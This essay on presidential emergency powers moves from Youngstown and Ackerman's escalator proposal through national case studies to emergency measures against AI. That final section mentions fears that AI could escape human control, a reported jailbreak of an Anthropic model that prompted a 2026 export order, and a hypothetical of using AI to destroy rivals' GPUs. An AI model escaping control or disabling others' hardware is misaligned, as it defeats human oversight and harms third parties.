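When no statute clearly covers what a president has done, American lawyers usually start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). With steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. He told Congress the next day, and Congress neither approved nor stopped him. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

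Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend on events.
3. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

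Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. He also rejected the argument that an emergency itself gives the president more power. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote, and "suspected that emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". After comparing Germany, France and Britain, he concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive who uses them controls them. The Roman rule about consuls rested on a similar idea.

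Under the National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency gains access to powers that Congress has already granted. By declaring one, he can often put himself in Jackson's first category, in which a president acts with Congress's authorization. This is consistent with Jackson's categories but not with his conclusion that emergency powers must be controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

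### Ackerman's emergency constitution

Ackerman argues that most emergency provisions serve the wrong purpose. Their drafters had in mind a threat to the state's existence, which might justify almost any measure. Like Gross, he thinks terrorists seldom pose such a threat to an established democracy, but an attack like that of September 11, 2001, causes panic. He argues that the government then needs temporary powers to reassure the public and prevent a second attack. The greater danger, in his view, is that it will keep those powers and become too strong in the long run.

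Ackerman proposes making emergency powers harder to renew the longer they last, an arrangement he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator". The president could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%.

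Ackerman would allow an emergency to be declared only after an actual attack that kills many civilians and threatens more attacks on a large scale. He would not accept a "clear and present danger" as grounds, because security services always report dangers and keep their evidence secret. He also rejects a fixed number of deaths as the threshold and leaves the judgment to politicians, since the legislature will soon vote on the emergency.

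The government's main power is to detain suspects for 45 to 60 days without the evidence a court would normally require. A prosecutor must promptly bring each prisoner before a judge and state the grounds on the record, though the prisoner cannot yet contest them. Lawyers may visit regularly, mainly to prevent torture, which remains absolutely forbidden. After that period the government must produce hard evidence or release the prisoner, and it may not use its emergency powers to arrest him again. The security services compensate innocent prisoners from their own budget, which gives the services a reason to find their mistakes early.

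Requiring a larger majority for each renewal gives the government a strong motive to hide abuses, because it needs the opposition's votes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full access to documents. The committees would report to the legislature before every renewal. He would also forbid censorship, partly because an opposition that could not speak freely might vote to end a state of emergency that was still needed. If the president ignored a lost vote, courts would have to start hearing habeas corpus petitions at once. Judges would then face the simple question of whether the president had the votes.

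South Africa's 1996 constitution already has a simpler version of Ackerman's proposal to require larger majorities each time an emergency is extended. An emergency lasts at most 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and each later extension needs 60%. The 60% threshold is a weak barrier if one party wins two thirds of the seats, as the African National Congress almost did in 1999. Poland allows an emergency of up to ninety days and a single extension of up to sixty. Ackerman thinks such a rigid limit invites lawbreaking, because the danger may not be over when the time runs out. An official who faced a real threat on the 151st day would be in the situation Gross's model addresses, where officials may break the law to protect the public and must answer for it afterward.

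### A worked example

Suppose terrorists attack the United States on March 1, 2027, and the president declares an emergency that day. Congress is in session, both houses must approve each renewal, every renewal lasts two months, and every member votes. The last two columns show how many votes in either house would end the emergency.

| Vote due by | Share needed to continue | Senators who could end it (of 100) | Representatives who could end it (of 435) |
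|---|---|---|---|
| March 8 | Simple majority | 51 | 218 |
| May 8 | 60% | 41 | 175 |
| July 8 | 70% | 31 | 131 |
| September 8, then every two months | 80% | 21 | 88 |

Ending the emergency at the first Senate vote takes 51 senators because the vice president could break a tie in the president's favor. If 79 senators voted on September 8 to continue the emergency and 21 voted to stop it, it would end after a little over six months, about as long as a Roman dictator's term. A suspect arrested on the first day would have had a hearing on the evidence by April 30.

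The president could not evade the result by declaring a new emergency, which the National Emergencies Act allows. A new declaration would still need 80% at first. The requirement would then fall every two months, to 70% in November, 60% in January and a simple majority in March 2028. After a second devastating attack, a new declaration would probably get the 80%.

Under the 1976 act, 34 senators can keep an emergency going against the wishes of everyone else in Congress, while under Ackerman's plan 21 can end one by voting against renewal. He expects this to affect behavior long before a renewal fails. A president who will need the opposition's votes for the next renewal has a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators who fear looking weak can support the first renewals and oppose later ones on the grounds that the situation is under control.

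The plan relies heavily on the good faith of the opposition. A minority could refuse to renew a necessary state of emergency in order to embarrass the president or win concessions on another issue. In the US Senate, the 21 members needed to block renewal could also represent very few people, since the eleven least populous states elect 22 senators and have less than 4% of the country's population. Ackerman accepts that others may prefer a slower escalator or a lower final percentage. But any version that prevents a determined majority from keeping emergency powers will also sometimes let a minority end them too early.

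### Tribe and Gudridge's objection

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticize the fashion for "talk of leaving the Constitution behind". They object equally to talk of protecting the Constitution from being distorted by necessity, an aim that fits Gross's reasons for breaking the law openly. They call Ackerman's proposal brave and the most ambitious of many attempts to solve a problem that Justice Jackson left unsolved. But, as their title suggests, they do not want a second constitution for emergencies.

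This worry is serious because officials who can easily detain people under separate emergency rules may stop asking whether an ordinary arrest or search warrant would do. Another critic, the law professor David Cole, argued in the same journal that the state has no moral right to imprison innocent people to reassure everyone else. Compensation reduces the injury but doesn't answer this objection, because the prisoners never agreed to the bargain.

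Ackerman can reply that officials detain people after an attack anyway, under a worse legal theory. When he wrote, the government was holding Jose Padilla, an American citizen, in a military prison without charge, as an "enemy combatant" in a war that might never end. Ackerman thought that a statute with strict limits would have made the government's legal position hopeless. In Jackson's terms, it would have moved the president from the zone of twilight to the lowest ebb. A second article, *This Is Not a War* (2004), returns to the danger of treating terrorism as a war. Ackerman's reply is a good answer to people who expect the ordinary rules to hold on their own, but it does not answer Cole's objection. Preventing a second attack is a better reason for detaining someone than reassuring the public, and Ackerman's argument would be stronger if it relied more on prevention.

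Ackerman also argues that judges cannot manage the problem alone. In a crisis they tend to let the government do what it wants, and over the following decades they regret it and tighten the rules. He thinks this cycle works if serious emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime, but he expected terrorism to bring them more often. No terrorist attack on the scale of September 11 has struck the United States in the twenty-five years since, which weakens his case for replacing the cycle there. His case may still be right for countries that suffer repeated attacks.

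### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislatures and courts defer to the executive in an emergency, and that they should, because the executive has more information and can act quickly and secretly. Judges who second-guess it will also make mistakes, they argue, and will have less knowledge to help correct them. They add that if a government balances liberty and security sensibly in normal times, a new threat should shift the balance toward security.

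They also doubt the two fears behind most proposals for reform, that officials will panic and that emergency powers will only accumulate. Officials may panic, but legislators and judges may too, and fear sometimes makes people notice real dangers. They see no reason why emergency powers should only accumulate, since Americans gained many civil liberties in the decades after the Second World War, and they think elections and public opinion restrain a president better than judges do.

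The argument for deference is strongest in the first days, when Ackerman would also let the president act alone. It weakens over time, because legislators can learn what the executive knows if it has to show them, which is the purpose of Ackerman's oversight committees. Posner and Vermeule are right that a judge may know less than the police about a particular suspect, but six months of detention usually gives the police time to assemble evidence that a judge can understand.

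Their prediction that legislators will defer is more troubling for Ackerman. *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2011) argues that the conditions that make his proposal necessary also prevent it from working. Ackerman admits that a constitutional amendment has no chance in the United States, so his escalator would have to be a statute. A frightened Congress could repeal it, or authorize detention under another law, by an ordinary majority. Congress has neglected the six-month reviews required by the 1976 act, which supports Vermeule's argument.

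Ackerman's plan does have one advantage over the National Emergencies Act. The act requires Congress to vote to stop an emergency, so lazy or timid legislators help the president. Under Ackerman's statute, an emergency would end unless Congress voted to continue it. Congress could repeal the statute, but only by a public vote on the restraint itself, and some members might find repeal harder to support than another routine extension. The statute would help against indifference, but a majority determined to keep the emergency powers would find a way to do so.

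### *Korematsu* and Gross's claim about ordinary law

Gross instead objects that accommodation changes ordinary law for the worse. He writes that officials are more likely to use a power that already exists than one they would first have to create.

He also traces how the Supreme Court came to read existing rules generously in crises that had less and less to do with war. In 1917, with war approaching, the Court let Congress impose an eight-hour day on the railroads to avert a national strike. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), it upheld a Minnesota law that gave homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages more time to pay during the Depression. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power" but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". That distinction lets a court uphold a measure it would normally strike down while denying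 that the Constitution has changed. The Minnesota law was fairly benign, but the same reasoning could justify much harsher measures.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. President Roosevelt had authorized the army in February 1942 to exclude people from military areas. The army used this power to remove about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, and the government held them in camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, was convicted for refusing to leave his home area. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that laws restricting a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and need the strictest scrutiny, but he accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly separate the disloyal from the loyal. In 1983 a federal judge threw out the conviction because the government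 had withheld evidence that undermined this claim.

The decision supports Gross's point about judges, since the Court announced a strict test and then let the government pass it with very little proof. Its later influence supports him less clearly. Judges came to use Black's sentence about suspect laws against discrimination, and the Court cited *Korematsu* in 1954 when it ended school segregation in Washington, D.C., and in 1967 when it struck down bans on interracial marriage. No court used the decision to uphold another mass removal, though Jackson had feared one would, and most later judges were ashamed of it. The strongest evidence for Gross is that the Court took so long to reject *Korematsu*, since until then nobody could be sure how judges would treat it after another attack.

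Ackerman agrees with Gross that emergency powers tend to become normal. But he thinks announcing a break with the law is a worse remedy, because officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up fear to keep their power. He would instead have a temporary statute cover detentions, so that judges need not manage the crisis or stretch the Constitution to permit them.

A statute of this kind would probably not have helped the Japanese Americans. In March 1942 Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders, with no recorded vote against the law, and it would have been very hard to find 21 senators willing to end the removal. Requiring rising majorities does not protect a persecuted group if almost no legislator will speak for it. Ackerman concedes that his escalator might do little for Arab Americans after September 11, though he expects it to work better in Europe, where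 Muslims are a larger share of the population.

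## Whether emergency powers stay temporary

Gross's case against legal emergency powers depends on his prediction that governments will keep them after the danger has passed and that crisis measures will become ordinary law. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to expect this in general. Governments have declared enough emergencies since the 1980s to test the prediction, at least roughly.

### Cross-country studies

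Most of the statistical work comes from two economists, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. In the introduction to their book *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. To compare the provisions, they score each constitution from 0 to 1. Half of the score measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other half measures what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

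Bjørnskov and Voigt's most direct test of Gross's prediction, *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), covers 850 emergencies. It measures how long countries took to return to their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties. A "fair share" recovered very rapidly, but others took a very long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power in an emergency.

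This supports the claim that countries take longer to recover when their constitutions grant more emergency power, which is a narrower claim than Gross's. But a national civil liberties score can recover while a particular power survives, because a new police power that affects a few thousand people barely changes the score. The score can also stay low because the war or insurgency that caused the emergency continues. The study could therefore understate normalization in some countries and overstate it in others.

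Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. These are relative increases. If 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a normal year, a 75% increase would mean 7 in 100 eroded under an emergency. The size of the revision suggests that the estimate is sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a government that already means to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency.

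Bjørnskov and Voigt also examined natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2021) recalls that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, even after they allowed for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. They take this as a sign that governments use the powers for their own benefit. However, they found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not. If the powers caused the extra deaths, the harm should have been greater when governments actually held them. The index may reflect something else about these countries, such as weak public administration.

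### The pandemic emergencies

Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months, which makes governments' reactions easier to compare. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt followed up to 158 countries day by day and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so gave them more power. Each extra 0.1 on a scale of the powers gained multiplied the daily odds of a declaration by about 2.3, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 3.3. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference.

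They conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant". Their estimates contradict the second claim, because higher numbers of recorded infections also raised the odds of declaring an emergency, and the effect was statistically significant. Governments apparently responded to both the virus and the prospect of power. Their evidence of abuse is also weaker than their summary suggests. They recorded 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests and crackdowns on "fake news", but governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely than others to take them. The clearest difference was among autocracies, where 52% of those whose constitutions offer large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offer little.

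This study explains why governments declared emergencies, but International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) gives better evidence of how long they kept them. International IDEA, which monitors democracy worldwide, counted as many as 93 emergencies in March 2020 but an average of 51 after July 1, although later waves of infection were much larger. Many governments therefore gave up their powers within months. Others renewed them repeatedly, and some were on their third or fourth emergency by the Omicron wave. Weak and middling democracies declared emergencies more often than strong democracies or authoritarian states. The University of Gothenburg's *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* reports a similar pattern and adds that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region already had.

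Two years into the pandemic, the wider damage to democracy looked limited. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reviews assessments that found the pandemic caused no further shift toward autocracy in 2020 and had only a small effect on democracy's global decline in 2021, though it worsened existing problems in some countries. In the United States, sixteen states have moved some emergency power from governors to legislatures. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders now expire after thirty days unless the legislature extends them. These findings and reforms support Posner and Vermeule's argument.

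The pandemic was a favorable test of whether emergency powers end, though, because lockdowns restricted nearly everyone and the majority had its own reasons to want them gone. Gross worries most about measures that affect "them" but not "us", and the public has much less reason to notice when those continue.

### France and Israel

On the night of November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. Officials could search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's permission. The state of emergency would expire after twelve days unless Parliament extended it. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and Parliament extended the emergency five more times.

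On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would lapse later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Parliament extended the emergency by six months. It ended on November 1, 2017, after nearly two years.

By then Parliament had put milder versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. Johnson lists among them restrictions on movement without a warrant, the closure of places of worship and security perimeters, and notes that the emergency measures fell disproportionately on Muslims. Under the new law, police needed a judge's approval to search a home, and officials could confine a suspect to his town but no longer to his house. Parliament added a sunset clause to end the most contested provisions in December 2020, then postponed the date to July 2021, and that month made the provisions permanent.

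The French state of emergency after the November 2015 attacks is the best modern evidence for Gross's argument. The legislature voted every few months, as the sunset clause required, and courts could hear complaints, but the government won every vote. Within weeks of the attacks, officials had also used the powers beyond their purpose, putting about two dozen climate activists under house arrest to keep them away from the Paris climate conference.

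Israel's emergency has never ended, and Johnson writes that it has become a "state of mind". The provisional legislature declared it in May 1948, during the war that followed independence, and since the 1990s the Knesset has had to renew it at least once a year. Under the emergency, the government can issue regulations that override statutes for three months, or longer if the Knesset agrees. In 1985 the government used them for a non-military purpose, freezing prices and wages as part of a plan to stop inflation.

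Israel has faced real danger from wars and terrorism throughout its history, but the Knesset's annual vote to renew the state of emergency no longer really depends on whether there is one. Some important statutes, including the 1979 law on detention without trial, apply only while the emergency is in force, so legislators who think it is out of date still have a strong reason to renew it. In 2012 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the emergency, partly because the government was working to end its laws' dependence on it, but the emergency is still in force.

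### Emergencies in the United States

About fifty national emergencies are in force in the United States. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Most of the others support sanctions against foreign governments, companies or individuals. Much as in Israel, ending an emergency would also end the measures that depend on it, in this case the sanctions. Few Americans notice these emergencies, so their number exaggerates how far they have changed American life, but it shows that yearly renewal has become a formality.

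President Trump has used emergencies for much larger policies. In 2025 he declared them over the Mexican border, the energy supply, the International Criminal Court, the trade deficit and Brazil's treatment of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The trade deficit was an unusual reason to declare an emergency, because the United States had run one every year for about half a century. In January 2026 he added emergencies over Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba.

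Trump imposed his tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. No president had used it to impose tariffs before. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. But the House had already adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the National Emergencies Act's deadline for a vote, so that the deadline would never arrive. When the House did vote, in February 2026, it opposed the Canadian tariffs 219 to 211, far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

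The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs that same month. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* it held by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. By then the tariffs had been in effect for about a year, and importers had paid well over $100 billion. The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was a real emergency, and the ruling left the declarations standing. So judges can limit what an emergency statute permits even when they will not question the emergency itself. Trump promptly turned to a 1974 trade law, which caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

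Congress did end one important national emergency, the one over Covid-19. President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The resolution passed easily because hardly anyone still wanted the emergency to continue.

### South Korea's six hours

Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the government and sympathizing with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers went to the parliament building. Legislators climbed over the fence to get in, while staff piled furniture in the corridors to block the soldiers.

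South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from President Yoon's own party, voted to demand this, and none voted against. Yoon agreed to lift martial law around half past four, six hours after declaring it.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and on April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. It found no war or comparable crisis to justify martial law, and said martial law ended quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, rather than the death penalty prosecutors had requested. He appealed.

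Yoon never admitted breaking the law. He maintained that declaring martial law was within his powers and that he had meant it as a warning to the opposition. The public and the courts could judge him anyway, because the declaration was public and the constitution gave the legislature the power to overrule it. Gross could rightly add that this rule alone would not have been enough, since legislators could not have used it if soldiers had cleared the chamber before the vote.

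### Design features of emergencies that ended early

Germany and Canada provide two more examples of emergency powers that ended.

| Emergency | How it was supposed to end | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2015 | Lapsed after 12 days unless Parliament extended it | Nearly two years, with some powers made permanent |
| Israel, 1948 | Lapses after a year at most unless the Knesset renews it | Still in force |
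| US tariffs, 2025 | Emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it | About a year, until the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs |
| South Korea, 2024 | President had to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demanded | Six hours |
| Canada, 2022 (truck blockades) | Lapsed after 30 days, and Parliament had to confirm it | Nine days |
| Germany, 2020 (Covid-19) | From 2021, lapsed after three months unless the Bundestag renewed it | Twenty months |

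An automatic expiry date did not reliably end an emergency. In France and Israel, legislatures kept voting to extend theirs. In Germany the expiry date helped, but only after an election. Extending the declaration required a majority vote, and the parties that formed the new government in 2021 let it lapse that November, while infections were at a record high. They passed a narrower set of restrictions in its place.

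The opposition's majority in South Korea's Assembly was essential, because the rule that a simple majority can end martial law would have been much less useful if Yoon's party had been in control. This supports Ackerman's idea of letting a minority block renewals. In France, six members opposed the first extension, so even his 80% requirement would not have stopped the emergency at the start, but it might have made the later extensions harder to pass.

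The amount of law that depends on an emergency also seems to affect whether it ends. In Canada and South Korea, the emergency powers were only a few days old and no policy depended on them, so withdrawing them did the government little harm beyond embarrassment. Before ending the emergencies in Israel or those behind American sanctions, the legislature would have to replace many existing arrangements. Canada's statute also requires a public inquiry after every emergency, so ministers knew that someone would examine their reasons. Johnson prefers the wartime and disaster provisions of Germany's constitution, which define several kinds of emergency and give the legislature a large part in ending most of them. But Germany has never declared the most serious kind, a state of defense, so nobody knows whether it would end on time.

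These are only six cases, and the features may not have caused the early endings. A blockade by truckers ends once the police tow the trucks, whereas the threat of terrorism has no obvious end. A state of emergency with weak public support will also tend to end sooner under almost any rules.

### Whether unlawful measures fade faster

Even if legal powers often outlast a crisis, Gross still needs to show that illegal measures do so less often. Studies of unlawful emergencies seem a natural place to check. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classed 115 of 853 declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that during the pandemic, by contrast,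 unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. That may be partly because countries with independent courts are better at catching violations, such as the nine-day one that New Zealand's judges found.

But we cannot tell from these figures whether unlawful emergencies end sooner. Bjørnskov and Voigt count an emergency as unconstitutional if the government declares it improperly, exceeds its powers during it, or lets it run past the maximum term. An emergency that lasts too long is therefore unlawful by definition, so comparing the durations of lawful and unlawful emergencies would be partly circular. The governments in the study had also declared their emergencies and usually claimed to be acting legally, as Yoon did, whereas Gross is interested in officials who say they have broken the law.

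Measures that governments never declare are harder still to count. The International Law Association's *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2025) distinguishes emergencies that governments declare and report to international bodies, those they declare but do not report, and those that exist in fact but are never declared. Argentina's president, for example, issued about fifty emergency decrees during the pandemic instead of declaring a state of emergency, and the Israel Democracy Institute describes an "undeclared rule by executive decree" in India under Narendra Modi. Antal names nine countries, among them China, Saudi Arabia and Tanzania, that dealt with the pandemic through executive measures without a clear legal basis. The index of emergency powers covers only constitutions, so it misses most of these measures, as well as the statute France used in 2015 and the one behind Trump's tariffs.

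Secret illegality is the hardest to count, and it can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose a secret practice has a 10% chance of being exposed in each year it continues. A practice that lasts a week will be exposed about once in five hundred cases, while one that lasts ten years will be exposed about 65% of the time. The illegal programs we know about are therefore likely to be the long ones, which makes illegality look more persistent than it is. On the other hand, programs that are still secret are missing from every count. Declared emergencies enter the statistics on the first day. Many of them are declared for floods and storms and end within weeks, so as a group they look more temporary than the powers that worry Gross.

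President Bush's program of intercepting communications without the surveillance court's approval suggests that illegal measures can also become normal. After a newspaper exposed the program, Congress legalized a version of it. The 2008 statute that protected the telephone companies also allowed the National Security Agency to collect foreigners' communications, including those with people in the United States, without a separate warrant for each target. Congress renewed this power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Gross can fairly object that nobody in the government had confessed, and that officials always insisted the program was legal. But Congress knew about the program and could have rejected it, so it might well have voted the same way after a confession.

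Gross needs to compare lawful emergency measures with illegal ones that officials openly admitted, in response to similar dangers, but there are too few admitted cases. The closest examples are Jefferson's purchase of military supplies in 1807 and the $2 million that Lincoln had the Treasury advance in 1861. Neither grew into a permanent program, but both were single payments, and a lawful payment would have ended just as quickly.

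## Emergency measures against AI and the powers used for them

Some AI researchers and executives fear that a very capable AI system could help someone carry out a devastating attack. Others fear that it could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A government that shared these fears might want to stop research, take products off the market or close buildings it would normally leave alone. The strongest American intervention so far came in June 2026, when an order from the commerce secretary led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take two new models offline for more than two weeks. The secretary used an export law and cited concern about foreign military intelligence rather than extinction.

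### Measures from mild to extreme

Most of the other measures are only proposals. In the table, a training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model.

| Measure | Who could order it | Whether current law allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | The developer, the European Commission or, under a disputed reading of export law, the US Commerce Department | Yes in the European Union, doubtful in the United States |
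| Halting a training run | The developer | No US or EU law clearly lets officials do it |
| Compulsory monitoring of computing hardware | Congress, or the president under existing statutes | Reporting requirements yes, constant inspection doubtful |
| Shutting or seizing a data center | The president in wartime, or a state governor in a declared emergency | Untested |
| Force against a data center abroad | A president or another government | Only in self-defense, with the host country's consent or with UN Security Council authorization |
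| A developer disabling its rivals' computers | Nobody; the company would decide | No |

Withdrawal is mild because the company keeps the model and can restore access, but it works only while the model stays on the company's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says AI already runs on phones, laptops and private networks, so officials would have to find all of it before they could switch it off.

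An export order could disrupt a training run without formally stopping it, by barring a developer's foreign employees from accessing the model's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warns that this might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the danger.

Seizing a data center would raise the same question of legal authority as Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, originally included a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers considered that power too cumbersome and slow for the steel crisis, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. The nearest surviving power is in the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. It is unclear whether that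 covers a data center, and the government would have to compensate the owner for taking it over.

The best-known proposal to use force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it. In *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters and track every graphics processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

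Countries that joined a treaty could consent to strikes on their own territory, but they could not consent for a country that never joined. Without a country's consent, the United Nations Charter allows force against it only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor and called it self-defense, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Bombing a data center that had not yet harmed anyone would be at least as hard to justify. American law would restrain a president less. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours and limits unauthorized fighting to about 60 days, but a single airstrike would be over long before that limit.

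A private developer might also act alone. Anthropic did so lawfully in April 2026, when it limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit flaws in other people's software. By contrast, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 about using a powerful AI to destroy the world's graphics processors before anyone else could build a dangerous system. He meant this as an illustration of the scale of action required, not as a plan, and it would be a crime almost everywhere. Gross's model does not fit such a case well because it concerns public officials whom voters can remove, whereas a company's directors hold no public office and most of the people they harmed would live in other countries.

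### The June 2026 order

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went to a smaller group of customers.

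Within days, officials learned of a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher, through Amazon's chief executive. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused.

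At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He wrote that, "until further notice", the company needed a license to provide either model abroad or to any foreign person, "wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

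Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not explain how they would use them or what evidence he had. Anthropic, which received only a verbal account of the jailbreak evidence, concluded that the jailbreak was the real reason for the order.

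Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) made three main objections. First, the technique was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Second, no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Third, the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

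Outsiders still can't tell how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called it minor, but had an obvious commercial interest in doing so. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to invent a problem, which somewhat supports the government's account. In the company's favor, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

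Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations, which included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). On June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the reported jailbreak, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

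### Whether export law covers remote access

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology essential to national security. He used an "is informed" letter, in which officials privately tell one company that it now needs a license. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies.

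Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main legal doubt, which is whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to his home country, but only if someone has "released" the technology to him. A user of Fable 5 receives answers to his questions but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

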